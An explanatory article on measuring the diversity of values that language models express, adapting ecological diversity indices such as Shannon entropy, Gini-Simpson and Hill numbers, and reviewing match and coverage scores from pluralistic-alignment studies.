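# Measuring the diversity of values a language model expresses, with methods from ecology

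## What it means to measure the diversity of a model's values

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each word at random from a weighted set of candidates. When the question is about values, the answers can take different positions. Researchers measure the diversity of a model's values by collecting many such answers, sorting them by position and calculating a number from the result. Much of the mathematics comes from ecology, where biologists have long tried to measure the diversity of species in a forest or a pond.

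*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose a researcher asks a model that question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation. Fifty answers favor broad expansion, thirty favor expansion with exemptions, and twenty favor keeping current access. Each position is a category, a group of statements that the researcher counts as the same value or opinion. A category's share, *p*, is the fraction of all counted statements that fall in it. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

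These shares are invented, and real models' answers are often more concentrated. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times under each condition. Depending on the question, the most common answer took up a median of 63% to 84% of the runs. If all answers were equally common, each would take up 20% of the runs on the study's five-point scales and 14% on its seven-point scales. Using only ten runs inflates the most common answer's share somewhat, since some answer will usually come out ahead by luck. Answers are also concentrated outside moral questions. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) asked models a hundred times to write about a famous physicist. The models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein.

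A person who gave three different answers to the same question in one week would seem undecided, but when a model answers a question a hundred times, the answers usually go to a hundred different people, each of whom sees one. The share of answers expressing each value therefore describes what a population of users will read, which is a good reason to care about it even if the model has no underlying values.

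### Expressed values and held values

The shares describe expressed values, which are the values and opinions that appear in a model's outputs under stated conditions. They don't show what the model believes or wants. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied expressed values in 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, and they judged it from the response alone. If a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and the model suggests reshaping the role, the response expresses "personal agency". If the model suggests using the mismatch to learn new skills, the response expresses "professional growth".

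Some researchers think models do hold values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed their answers in the same ten-dimensional space as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The more advanced models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group of people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an internal value system, a stable core around which individual answers fluctuate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs by asking whether one hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs, lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs".

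Both results rest on regularities in outputs, which show that expressed values can be stable and predictable. Whether a model with such stable outputs holds those values depends on how one defines holding a value. What a model says about itself is also a poor guide to its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and giving way to a user's pushback. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their measured behavior at just 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Framing the choice as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the correlation to 0.09. A model that voices many values in conversation may therefore not act on many, and a diversity score computed from its statements measures only the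 diversity of the values it states.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Much of the demand for diversity scores comes from pluralistic alignment, a branch of research on making AI systems serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims for this research.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of policy ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A single long response can achieve Overton pluralism by laying out all three positions on car-free streets.

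Steerable pluralism means adopting a perspective on request. If a user asks the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answer should follow from that priority. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If half of a city's residents want broad expansion, half of the model's answers should favor it.

Sorensen and colleagues note that the Overton and distributional aims may conflict. On the streets question, a model that lays out all three positions in every answer gives them equal room, however many residents support each. It could instead match the residents' split by taking one position per answer, but then each user would see only one of the three views.

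A diversity number helps most with the Overton aim, but even there it can only show how many positions appear, not whether anyone holds them or whether an important one is missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for both the fraction of human-supported positions that the model covers and the fraction of the model's positions that have human support.

For the distributional aim, a model can have the same diversity score as a population without matching its distribution of values, though different scores do show a mismatch. Suppose residents split 50/30/20 over the three positions and the model splits 20/30/50. Any index that uses only the sizes of the shares gives both the same score, because it ignores which position has which share. But 30 of the model's hundred answers would have to move from the third position to the first to match the residents. A diversity score is least useful for the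 steerable aim, which requires the model to represent a requested perspective faithfully. A model can change its answers a great deal by caricaturing that perspective.

More diversity is also not always better. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if nearly everyone in the reference population agrees, a concentrated set of answers is the correct one. But researchers have mostly worried about too little diversity. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and please human raters. They measured the distance between each model's survey answers and those of American respondents, where 0 means identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Across the models they tested, the answers also became less spread out after training. Those models are now several generations old,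 so the result is more useful for understanding why researchers began to measure diversity than for describing current systems.

### The steps of a measurement

Getting from a model to a number takes seven steps, and each contains a choice that can change the result.

1. Choose the prompts and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.
2. Sample the answers.
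3. Split each answer into statements, since one answer may express several values.
4. Assign the statements to categories.
5. Decide on weights: how much rare categories count, and whether similar categories count as partly the same.
6. Compute an index.
7. Compare the result with another model, another prompt or a human population.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, carried out the whole sequence with factual claims instead of values. They prompted 27 systems on 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates for each topic, and used a language model to split the responses into about 70 million individual claims. They added a claim to a cluster when it and at least one claim already there implied each other. From the cluster shares they computed an entropy-based index. Before comparing systems, they reduced the samples to the same estimated completeness.

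To collect a model's answers, a researcher can sample written answers, read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the first word or word fragment of each answer option, or ask the model to estimate percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. They want studies to report the temperature, the prompt format, the order of the options and the number of samples.

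How the researcher splits the text into units matters just as much. For the model that lays out all three positions on car-free streets in every answer, counting whole answers puts all one hundred in a single category, "presents three views", which is the lowest possible diversity. Counting statements in the same text gives three categories with equal shares. Both counts are correct, but the first measures how much answers differ from one another, and the second measures the range of views a single reader sees.

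Researchers often use embeddings for the sorting step. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar wording and topics get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts can have a high cosine similarity and still disagree, since a sentence supporting car-free streets and a sentence opposing them share most of their words.

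### Three basic indices

Richness is the number of categories that occur, whatever their shares. For the streets question it is 3, and it would still be 3 if the split were 98/1/1. Richness therefore omits differences in frequency, which can be large. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations, but "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

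Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. It comes from information theory and measures the average uncertainty about the category of the next statement:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all categories, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the streets question, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so H is about 1.03. If all answers fell into one category, H would be 0. With three categories, H is at most ln 3, about 1.10, which it reaches when the shares are equal.

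*More Is Not More* (2026), a paper on opinion diversity in simulations, treats high entropy over the meanings of a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty when the question is factual, and of several reasonable viewpoints when it is open-ended. Wu and Bodhwani are more cautious. They say high entropy may reflect either real human disagreement or unsupported uncertainty, and that entropy alone can't be used to tell which.

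The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two statements drawn at random fall in different categories:

1 − Σ p²

For the streets question, this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. This index is the easiest of the three for users to interpret. If two people each ask the model the question once, there is a 62% chance that they will get different positions.

All three indices treat every pair of categories as equally different, an assumption that Frerebeau (2025), in *Alpha Diversity*, notes for diversity indices in ecology. Broad expansion and expansion with exemptions are closer to each other than either is to keeping current access, but none of the three indices reflects this. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, divides diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the individuals are spread over them) and disparity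 (how much the types differ). Richness measures only variety. Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index combine variety and balance, in different proportions, but don't measure disparity.

### The same problem in ecology

An ecologist who surveys a wood produces the same kind of table, listing each species and its number of individuals. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) compares two bird communities. The first has four species, but most of its birds belong to one of them. The second has three species in equal numbers. Someone who thinks every species is precious will call the first more diverse, while someone who cares about balance will choose the second. Leinster regards neither view as wrong. But counting species can mislead because it ignores how common each one is. For example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human.

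From the 1940s on, ecologists proposed many indices to combine the number of species with their evenness. In 1971 Hurlbert argued in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* that the effort had failed. Ecologists had defined diversity in so many ways that the term conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Nobody had found an objective rule for weighing the number of species against their evenness, and Hurlbert doubted that anyone would. Ecologists were left with a "plethora of indices", each supported by at least one person's intuition, and different indices could rank the same communities in opposite orders.

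The same problem arises with language models. Suppose one model expresses one position in half its answers and spreads the other half evenly over ten other positions, while a second divides its answers equally among five.

| Shares | Richness | Shannon entropy | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.5, ten of 0.05 | 11 | 1.84 | 0.725 |
| Five of 0.2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The first model is more diverse by richness and entropy, but the second is more diverse by the Gini-Simpson index, because two users are more likely to get different positions from it. More sampling would not resolve this disagreement, because it comes from the formulas.

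Hurlbert proposed giving up on diversity in general and measuring properties with a direct interpretation. One was the probability that two individuals who meet belong to different species, also called the Gini-Simpson index. Hurlbert saw no value in calculating even that unless someone specifically wanted to know it. This advice seems right for a model's values, because a researcher who wants to know how often two users hear different positions has reason to choose a different index from one looking for rarely voiced positions. Ecologists later brought many of the rival indices into one family by converting them to effective numbers. An effective number is the number of equally common categories that would give the same index value.

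Research on language processing is now in roughly the same position as ecology was when Hurlbert wrote. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 100 diversity measures in the field, with less consensus than ecologists have reached. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève and de Marneffe, 2025) reviewed over 300 papers and found that most relied on richness or the average distance between items, and almost none measured balance alone.

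## The scores now in use: match, coverage and spread

Richness, Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index are spread scores, which measure how widely a model's answers vary, whether or not anyone agrees with them. Research on pluralistic alignment also uses two kinds of score that require human data. Match scores compare the share of each answer in the model's output with its share in a human population. Coverage scores measure how many of the viewpoints that people hold appear in the model's output at all. Match scores suit the distributional aim, and coverage scores suit the Overton aim. Spread scores suit neither exactly, but they are the easiest to compute because they need only the model's outputs.

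### Match

The simplest match score is the total variation distance. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the model's share, then

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance between the model's and the population's shares of each answer is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and the population have no answer in common. If 30 of a model's 100 answers on car-free streets would have to change to match the residents' shares, the distance is 0.3.

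The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes a detour through the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q), and measures how far each lies from it:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. Comparing P with Q directly fails if the model never gives an answer that some people give, because the formula then divides by zero. M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers report its square root instead, and Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity and base they used.

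Match scores for language models go back to two datasets from 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to panels of Americans. They compared nine models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. They read off the probability that a model assigned to each option's letter instead of sampling answers. They then set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

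Santurkar and colleagues decided against total variation because survey options usually have an order. Suppose everyone in a survey says that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, although the first model is plainly closer. They used the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each step along the scale as 1. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so they defined agreement on a question as

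1 − W/(N − 1)

and averaged it over all questions. On the four-point gun question, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model. Training on human feedback made the match worse, and one OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Those models are long out of use, but researchers still use the method.

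*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on cross-national surveys, and its score measures how similar a model's answers are to those of people in each country separately. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge on the dataset's page that the surveys may have limited validity for language models.

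Researchers still use both datasets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) evaluates methods on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions, which yield 28,763 country-question pairs, each with its own distribution of human answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the human answer shares in OpinionQA. The model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before this training. Choosing the single best temperature for all questions lowered the 0.22 only to 0.17. Changing the temperature makes the model's answer shares more or less even but keeps their order, so it can't correct a model that ranks the answers differently from people.

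Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books. The answers have no natural order, so Jo measured total variation. Training lowered it by seven points on new questions, but only to 0.67. Training also made the model worse at creative tasks.

A model can score well on match and still fail in two ways. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences is wrong by 0.6 on each group, yet its overall split is 50/50, the same as the population's. In their other example, a group splits 70/20/10 over three answers and the model predicts 70/30/0. Total variation is only 0.1, but the model omits an answer that 10% of the group gives.

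### Coverage

A coverage score picks up the dropped answer. Let O_H be the set of viewpoints that people in the reference population hold, and O_M the set that appears in the model's output. Viewpoint coverage is the fraction of the human set that the model represents:

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

The vertical bars mean the number of members in a set, and ∩ means the members common to both sets. The model that predicts 70/30/0 has a coverage of 2/3.

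With free text, someone has to decide which viewpoints exist and whether a response represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, left both decisions to survey participants. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 concern American political disputes, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether family should always stick together. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions, an average of about 60 people per question.

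For each question, participants wrote a short answer. They then read responses from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten answers from other participants.

An algorithm grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The algorithm chose the number of groups separately for each question, and found an average of 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. Participants approved of 85% of the statements written by members of their own group and 49% of those from outside it, so the groups differ but overlap. A viewpoint is covered if its group gives the response a mean rating of at least 4. Coverage for a question is the fraction of its groups that are covered, and a model's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions.

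The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. o4-mini's weighted score was 0.66, because 61% of participants supported one of the two viewpoints it covered, that gun laws should be stricter.

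Across all questions, after adjusting for difficulty, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69. Seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, since people who hold the same view don't all agree on whether a response represents it.

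The small groups are also somewhat suspect. With about 60 people split into as many as 19 groups on a question, some groups contain a single person. On universal basic income, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 covered one of six viewpoints, and only one participant (1.7%) held it. The unweighted score gives that view the same weight as the majority's. That may be right if the evidence leaves the view open, but one person is hardly the significant part of the population that Sorensen and colleagues refer to in their definition of a reasonable answer.

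The cut-off of 4 is also a choice, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried values down to 3.6. The top three models stayed the same, but the order of the models below them changed. The typical correlation with the original ranking was 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order.

Surveying people again for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. On the 15 political questions, the predicted scores ranked the original eight models much as people's ratings had. The predicted scores for three newer models were 0.35 (Grok 4), 0.33 (GPT-5.1) and 0.19 (Gemini 3 Pro). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.33 on predicted ratings and 0.23 on people's actual ratings, an error as large as many of the gaps between models. Such predictions also call for caution because *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from structured arguments,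 found that language models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text.

OvertonBench's coverage scores can also be compared with political neutrality, which some developers treat as a goal. Seven of its models and its 15 political questions appear in Model Slant, an earlier dataset in which users judged how far responses leaned toward one American party. Models that users judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and that an answer with several views can look biased by comparison. The explanation is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. A better reason to measure coverage and neutrality separately is that, by definition, a response can have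 one without the other.

Coverage also depends on what the user has revealed to the model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its viewpoints from natural discussions, breaks them into separate claims, and checks how many of the claims a model's response includes. Coverage fell systematically once the user had revealed a belief. A benchmark whose questions all come without context will miss this effect.

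### Spread, and an example with three models

Alongside the indices based on shares, researchers often measure spread as the average distance between answers:

D = the mean of d(i, j) over all pairs of answers i and j

Here d is usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A hundred answers give 4,950 pairs. If d is instead 1 for answers in different categories and 0 for answers in the same one, D is the Gini-Simpson index, apart from a small correction for sample size. Neither version of D uses data on what people think.

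To compare the three kinds of score, suppose a city's residents split 70/20/10 among broad expansion of car-free streets, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access. One model gives these positions in the same shares as the residents. A second reverses the shares to 10/20/70, and a third gives each position equally often. The effective number in the last column is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy.

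| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Coverage | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.23 |
| 10/20/70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.23 |
| One third each | 0.37 | 0.07 | 1 | 3.00 |

The reversed model has the same spread as the perfect one, even though it gives the residents' least popular position 70% of the time. The even-handed model has the highest spread, but it gives the rarest position three times as often as residents hold it. Coverage is the same for all three models, because a position only has to turn up once to count. A researcher who reported only a match score would rank the perfect model first, while one who reported only spread would rank the even-handed model first.

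The best column for choosing a model depends on the model's purpose. For a simulated opinion poll, only the first model is suitable. For a tool that helps residents think through the question, the third may be better than the first, since users would see the minority positions more often. The second is hard to defend for either purpose.

### Covering the topics without covering the perspectives

In real text, too, a model can score well on coverage and poorly on match, or the reverse. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared generated book reviews with reviews from Goodreads. For each book they took 1,000 human reviews, split them into sentences, and grouped the sentences by their embeddings into clusters they call aspects. One aspect, for example, collected remarks about how long the author takes to write a book. Coverage is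 the percentage of aspects that appear at least once in a model's reviews. Match is measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each aspect appears in the model's reviews and in the human ones.

They generated reviews with a plain prompt at temperature 0.7, with the same prompt at temperature 1.5, and with personas, using a different character description for each review. The table gives coverage in percent, followed by the divergence.

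| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 / 0.33 | 51.9 / 0.30 | 65.5 / 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 / 0.25 | 76.1 / 0.23 | 92.2 / 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 / 0.22 | 76.9 / 0.21 | 97.9 / 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 / 0.23 | 83.8 / 0.21 | 75.6 / 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 / 0.27 | 74.4 / 0.24 | 69.1 / 0.24 |

Personas worked best for three of the models, while the two OLMo models gained more coverage from a higher temperature. With personas, Gemini 2.5's outputs covered nearly everything that human reviewers mention. The proportions still differed from those in human reviews, with a divergence of 0.12, and Majer and colleagues found that the rarer aspects remained underrepresented.

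They then described each whole review by the mix of aspects in it, which they treat as the reviewer's perspective, and sorted these mixes into five groups per book. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the groups. Gemini 2.5 with personas covered 33.8%, and no model under any setting covered more than 52%. So a model can mention every topic and still combine the topics in the same one or two ways. Five groups per book is a coarse division, and book reviews aren't statements of values in the usual sense, but the same thing could easily happen with values. A model might mention liberty, fairness and tradition somewhere in a hundred answers, yet rank them in the same order in almost every answer.

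### A human baseline

A coverage of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how high people would score. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) provides that comparison by scoring a second sample of humans as if it were a model. It turns every answer into an embedding, rather than assigning it to a category, and draws a ball around each human answer. The radius is the median distance from a human answer to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbor. Coverage is the fraction of human answers with at least one model answer inside their ball. The in-boundary rate is the fraction of model answers that land inside at least one ball.

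Their example task is to name uses for a rope. Four people answer "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model answers "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both lasso answers and its second is the same as the swing answer, so it covers three of the four human answers and coverage is 3/4. No person gave an answer close to the lash, so two of the model's three answers are in-boundary and the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

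Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the rope task, listing ten unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. For each comparison they drew two human samples that did not overlap. They used one as the reference and scored the other, along with a model sample of the same size, against it. The human samples covered about 0.89 of the reference on every task, while the models' average coverage ranged from 0.21 to 0.55, depending on the task and the temperature.

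A fresh sample of people scores only 0.89, so the models' shortfall is their distance from 0.89 rather than from 1. OvertonBench has no such baseline and compares its models with a maximum of 1, so nobody knows how much of that gap a thoughtful person writing a balanced answer would close.

The models' coverage relative to humans depends heavily on the size of the balls. On the rope task, it was 21% of the human figure with small balls and 60% with large ones. The models' coverage stayed below the human figure at every radius Yang and colleagues tried, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size. The shortfall was largest for unusual answers, far from what most people said. If the same holds for opinions, which none of the three tasks tested, the shortfall would be largest for minority views.

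### Why coverage needs validity

A model could get full coverage by listing every position imaginable. The list would include all the views that people hold, buried among views that nobody holds. Validity, the second fraction that Wu and Bodhwani ask for, guards against this by dividing the same overlap by the size of the model's set:

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

If a model lists twenty positions on car-free streets, including the three that residents hold, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.15. Researchers also have to merge paraphrases before they count positions, or they could count the same position several times.

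OvertonBench has no validity score. Its participants rate only whether a response represents their own view, so adding claims that nobody supports does not directly lower a response's score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the question of how length and hedging affect the ratings to future work.

The omission matters more once coverage becomes a training target. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for the fraction of reference perspectives they covered. Several generated sentences could match the same reference, which made the count unreliable. So they allowed each reference only one match and added a reward for uniqueness, the number of distinct perspectives in a response divided by the number it lists. On an automated test of coverage, a model with three billion parameters scored 27.2 before training,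 when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training.

These rewards stop a model from repeating itself, but not from inventing unsupported perspectives. Such a perspective leaves coverage unchanged and can raise uniqueness if it differs from the others. The perspectives in the reference set were also generated by a machine and only reviewed by people afterward, so a high score shows agreement with a list that may differ from what a survey would find.

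Validity depends on how complete the human reference is, because a sensible position that no one in a small sample voiced counts as invalid. Yang and colleagues scored the validity of individual answers with an in-boundary rate, and about a tenth of the answers in their second human sample fell outside the boundary drawn from the first. The models' answers fell outside less often than people's on all three tasks, because the models kept to common answers. A very high validity can therefore be a sign that a model's answers are narrow, so validity and coverage are easiest to interpret together, with a human baseline for both.

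### Is diversity good in itself?

Spread scores have no such safeguard. If the model that matched the residents at 70/20/10 switched one answer in ten from broad expansion to a ban on walking, its shares would become 60/20/10/10. The effective number would rise by a third, from 2.23 to 2.97, because of a position that no resident holds. None of the other scores would improve. Coverage would stay at 1, validity would drop to 0.75, and total variation would rise from 0 to 0.1.

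Random answers do even better. With a fixed list of *k* categories, any index that combines richness with evenness is highest when all the shares are equal, which is what a model achieves by ignoring the question and picking at random. For Shannon entropy, the mathematics makes this explicit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's shares from an even split is

Σ p ln(p / (1/k)) = ln k − H

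so raising the entropy H is the same as moving closer to an imaginary population divided equally among all the positions. A spread score can seem to avoid the awkward decision about whose views should count. Used as a target, it makes that decision anyway, in favor of a population that rarely exists.

A fall in spread can also be harmless. Researchers had reported that models' answers become less diverse after alignment training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 paper, reexamined this for open-ended questions and attributed most of the drop to two effects of the training. The training suppressed irrelevant and unhelpful content, and it produced longer responses that each combined information from several of the original model's answers, which made the responses more alike.

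Higher match or coverage isn't always the right goal. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching some groups more closely would mean matching racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. They intend their scores to help people understand a model, and warn against optimizing them indiscriminately. Yang and colleagues likewise say that broader coverage isn't automatically desirable, and leave it to researchers and the communities concerned to decide when it is.

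The spread score rewards a new insight and a random remark equally, so someone has to read the answers to tell them apart. People who value diversity for its own sake might argue that a society benefits from hearing unusual positions, including some that nobody yet holds. That is a reasonable argument for exploration, but it doesn't justify using the spread score to measure it.

Spread is still useful as a warning. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time to a question on which people are known to disagree can't be matching them. Researchers can cheaply check thousands of questions for such cases before paying for a survey to find out which views are missing.

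## Turning an index into an effective number of values

When a model's spread score falls after an update, a researcher wants to know whether the model has lost a little of its range or most of it. The raw indices are bad at showing this. Suppose a continent has a million equally common species, and a disaster leaves only ten thousand of them, again equally common. The Gini-Simpson index for *n* equally common species is 1 − 1/*n*, so it falls from 0.999999 to 0.9999. Losing 99% of the species lowers the index by only about 0.01%.

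The index is correct as a probability, since two animals drawn at random were almost certain to belong to different species before the disaster and still are. But its percentage drop is not the percentage drop in diversity. According to *What do we mean by diversity?* (Jost, 2019), biologists commonly made this mistake, comparing percentage changes in richness, Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index as if all three had the same units. Richness is a count, Shannon entropy is a logarithmic measure, and the Gini-Simpson index is a probability that can't go above 1.

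Shannon entropy reflects large losses better, but still poorly. The entropy of *n* equally common species is ln *n*, so in the same disaster it falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. In Leinster's comparison of two other losses, a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species lowers the entropy by 17%, while losing one of four equally common species lowers it by 21%. Judged by percentage change in entropy, theoss of one species out of four is therefore the larger loss.

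Language models express far fewer than a million values, but the Gini-Simpson index flattens out near 1 long before that. If a model went from expressing 100 equally common values to 20, its index would fall only from 0.99 to 0.95, and someone comparing the two scores could easily conclude that little had changed.

### Solving for the effective number

The remedy is to convert each index to an effective number. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost (2006) does this by calculating the index for D equally common categories, each with a share of 1/D, setting the result equal to the measured value, and solving for D, which is the effective number.

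For the Gini-Simpson index, the D squared shares add up to D × 1/D², which is 1/D. If the measured index is x, then

1 − 1/D = x, so D = 1/(1 − x)

For Shannon entropy, each of the D terms is (1/D) ln D, and together they make ln D. If the measured entropy is H, then

ln D = H, so D = e^H

A model's answers on car-free streets split 50/30/20. Their Gini-Simpson index of 0.62 converts to 1/0.38, or 2.63 effective positions, and their entropy of 1.03 converts to 2.80. Richness is already an effective number, so it stays at 3. For the continent hit by the disaster, both converted indices fall from a million to ten thousand, as they should.

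Jost compares a raw index to the radius of a sphere. The radius and volume rise and fall together, but an engineer who used one in place of the other would get dangerously wrong results. In one of Jost's examples, a site's Shannon entropy falls from 4.5 to 4.1 after a treatment. Researchers usually call a difference like that small and then test whether it is statistically significant, but it means the effective number of species has fallen from 90 to 60.

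Effective numbers can also make it easier to judge the size of a gain in diversity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' open-ended answers are, collected 50 responses for each combination of topic, prompt wording and model. Rewording the prompts raised an embedding-based measure of spread in every case, and the most common idea's share of the responses fell from 0.39 to about 0.19. But the effective number of ideas rose by less than one, from 3.34 to 3.99 when the prompt gave the model a poet's persona and to 3.97 when it told the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The study therefore does not claim that the models produced more countable ideas.

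### The Hill numbers

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill put richness and the two converted indices into a single formula. The results are now called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the categories that occur. The researcher chooses q, which is called the order and is normally zero or more.

At q = 0, every p^0 equals 1, so the sum counts the categories. The outer exponent, 1/(1 − q), is also 1, so the result is richness. At q = 2, the outer exponent is −1, so the result is 1/Σp², the same number we get by converting the Gini-Simpson index.

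At q = 1 the exponent would be 1/0, so the formula itself has no value there, but it has a limit. Taking logarithms gives

ln D_q = ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, Σp^q approaches the sum of the shares, which is 1, so the numerator and denominator of ln D_q = ln(Σp^q)/(1 − q) both approach 0. L'Hôpital's rule lets us replace each with its derivative with respect to q. The numerator's derivative approaches Σ p ln p, and the denominator's is −1. The limit of ln D_q is therefore −Σ p ln p, which is the Shannon entropy H, so D₁ = e^H.

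A higher order gives rare categories less weight. Leinster explains why by treating diversity as average rarity. A category with share p has a rarity of 1/p, so the three positions on car-free streets have rarities of 2, 3.33 and 5. Every Hill number is an average of these rarities, weighted by the shares, and q decides which kind of average. At q = 0 it is the ordinary arithmetic mean:

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 5 = 3

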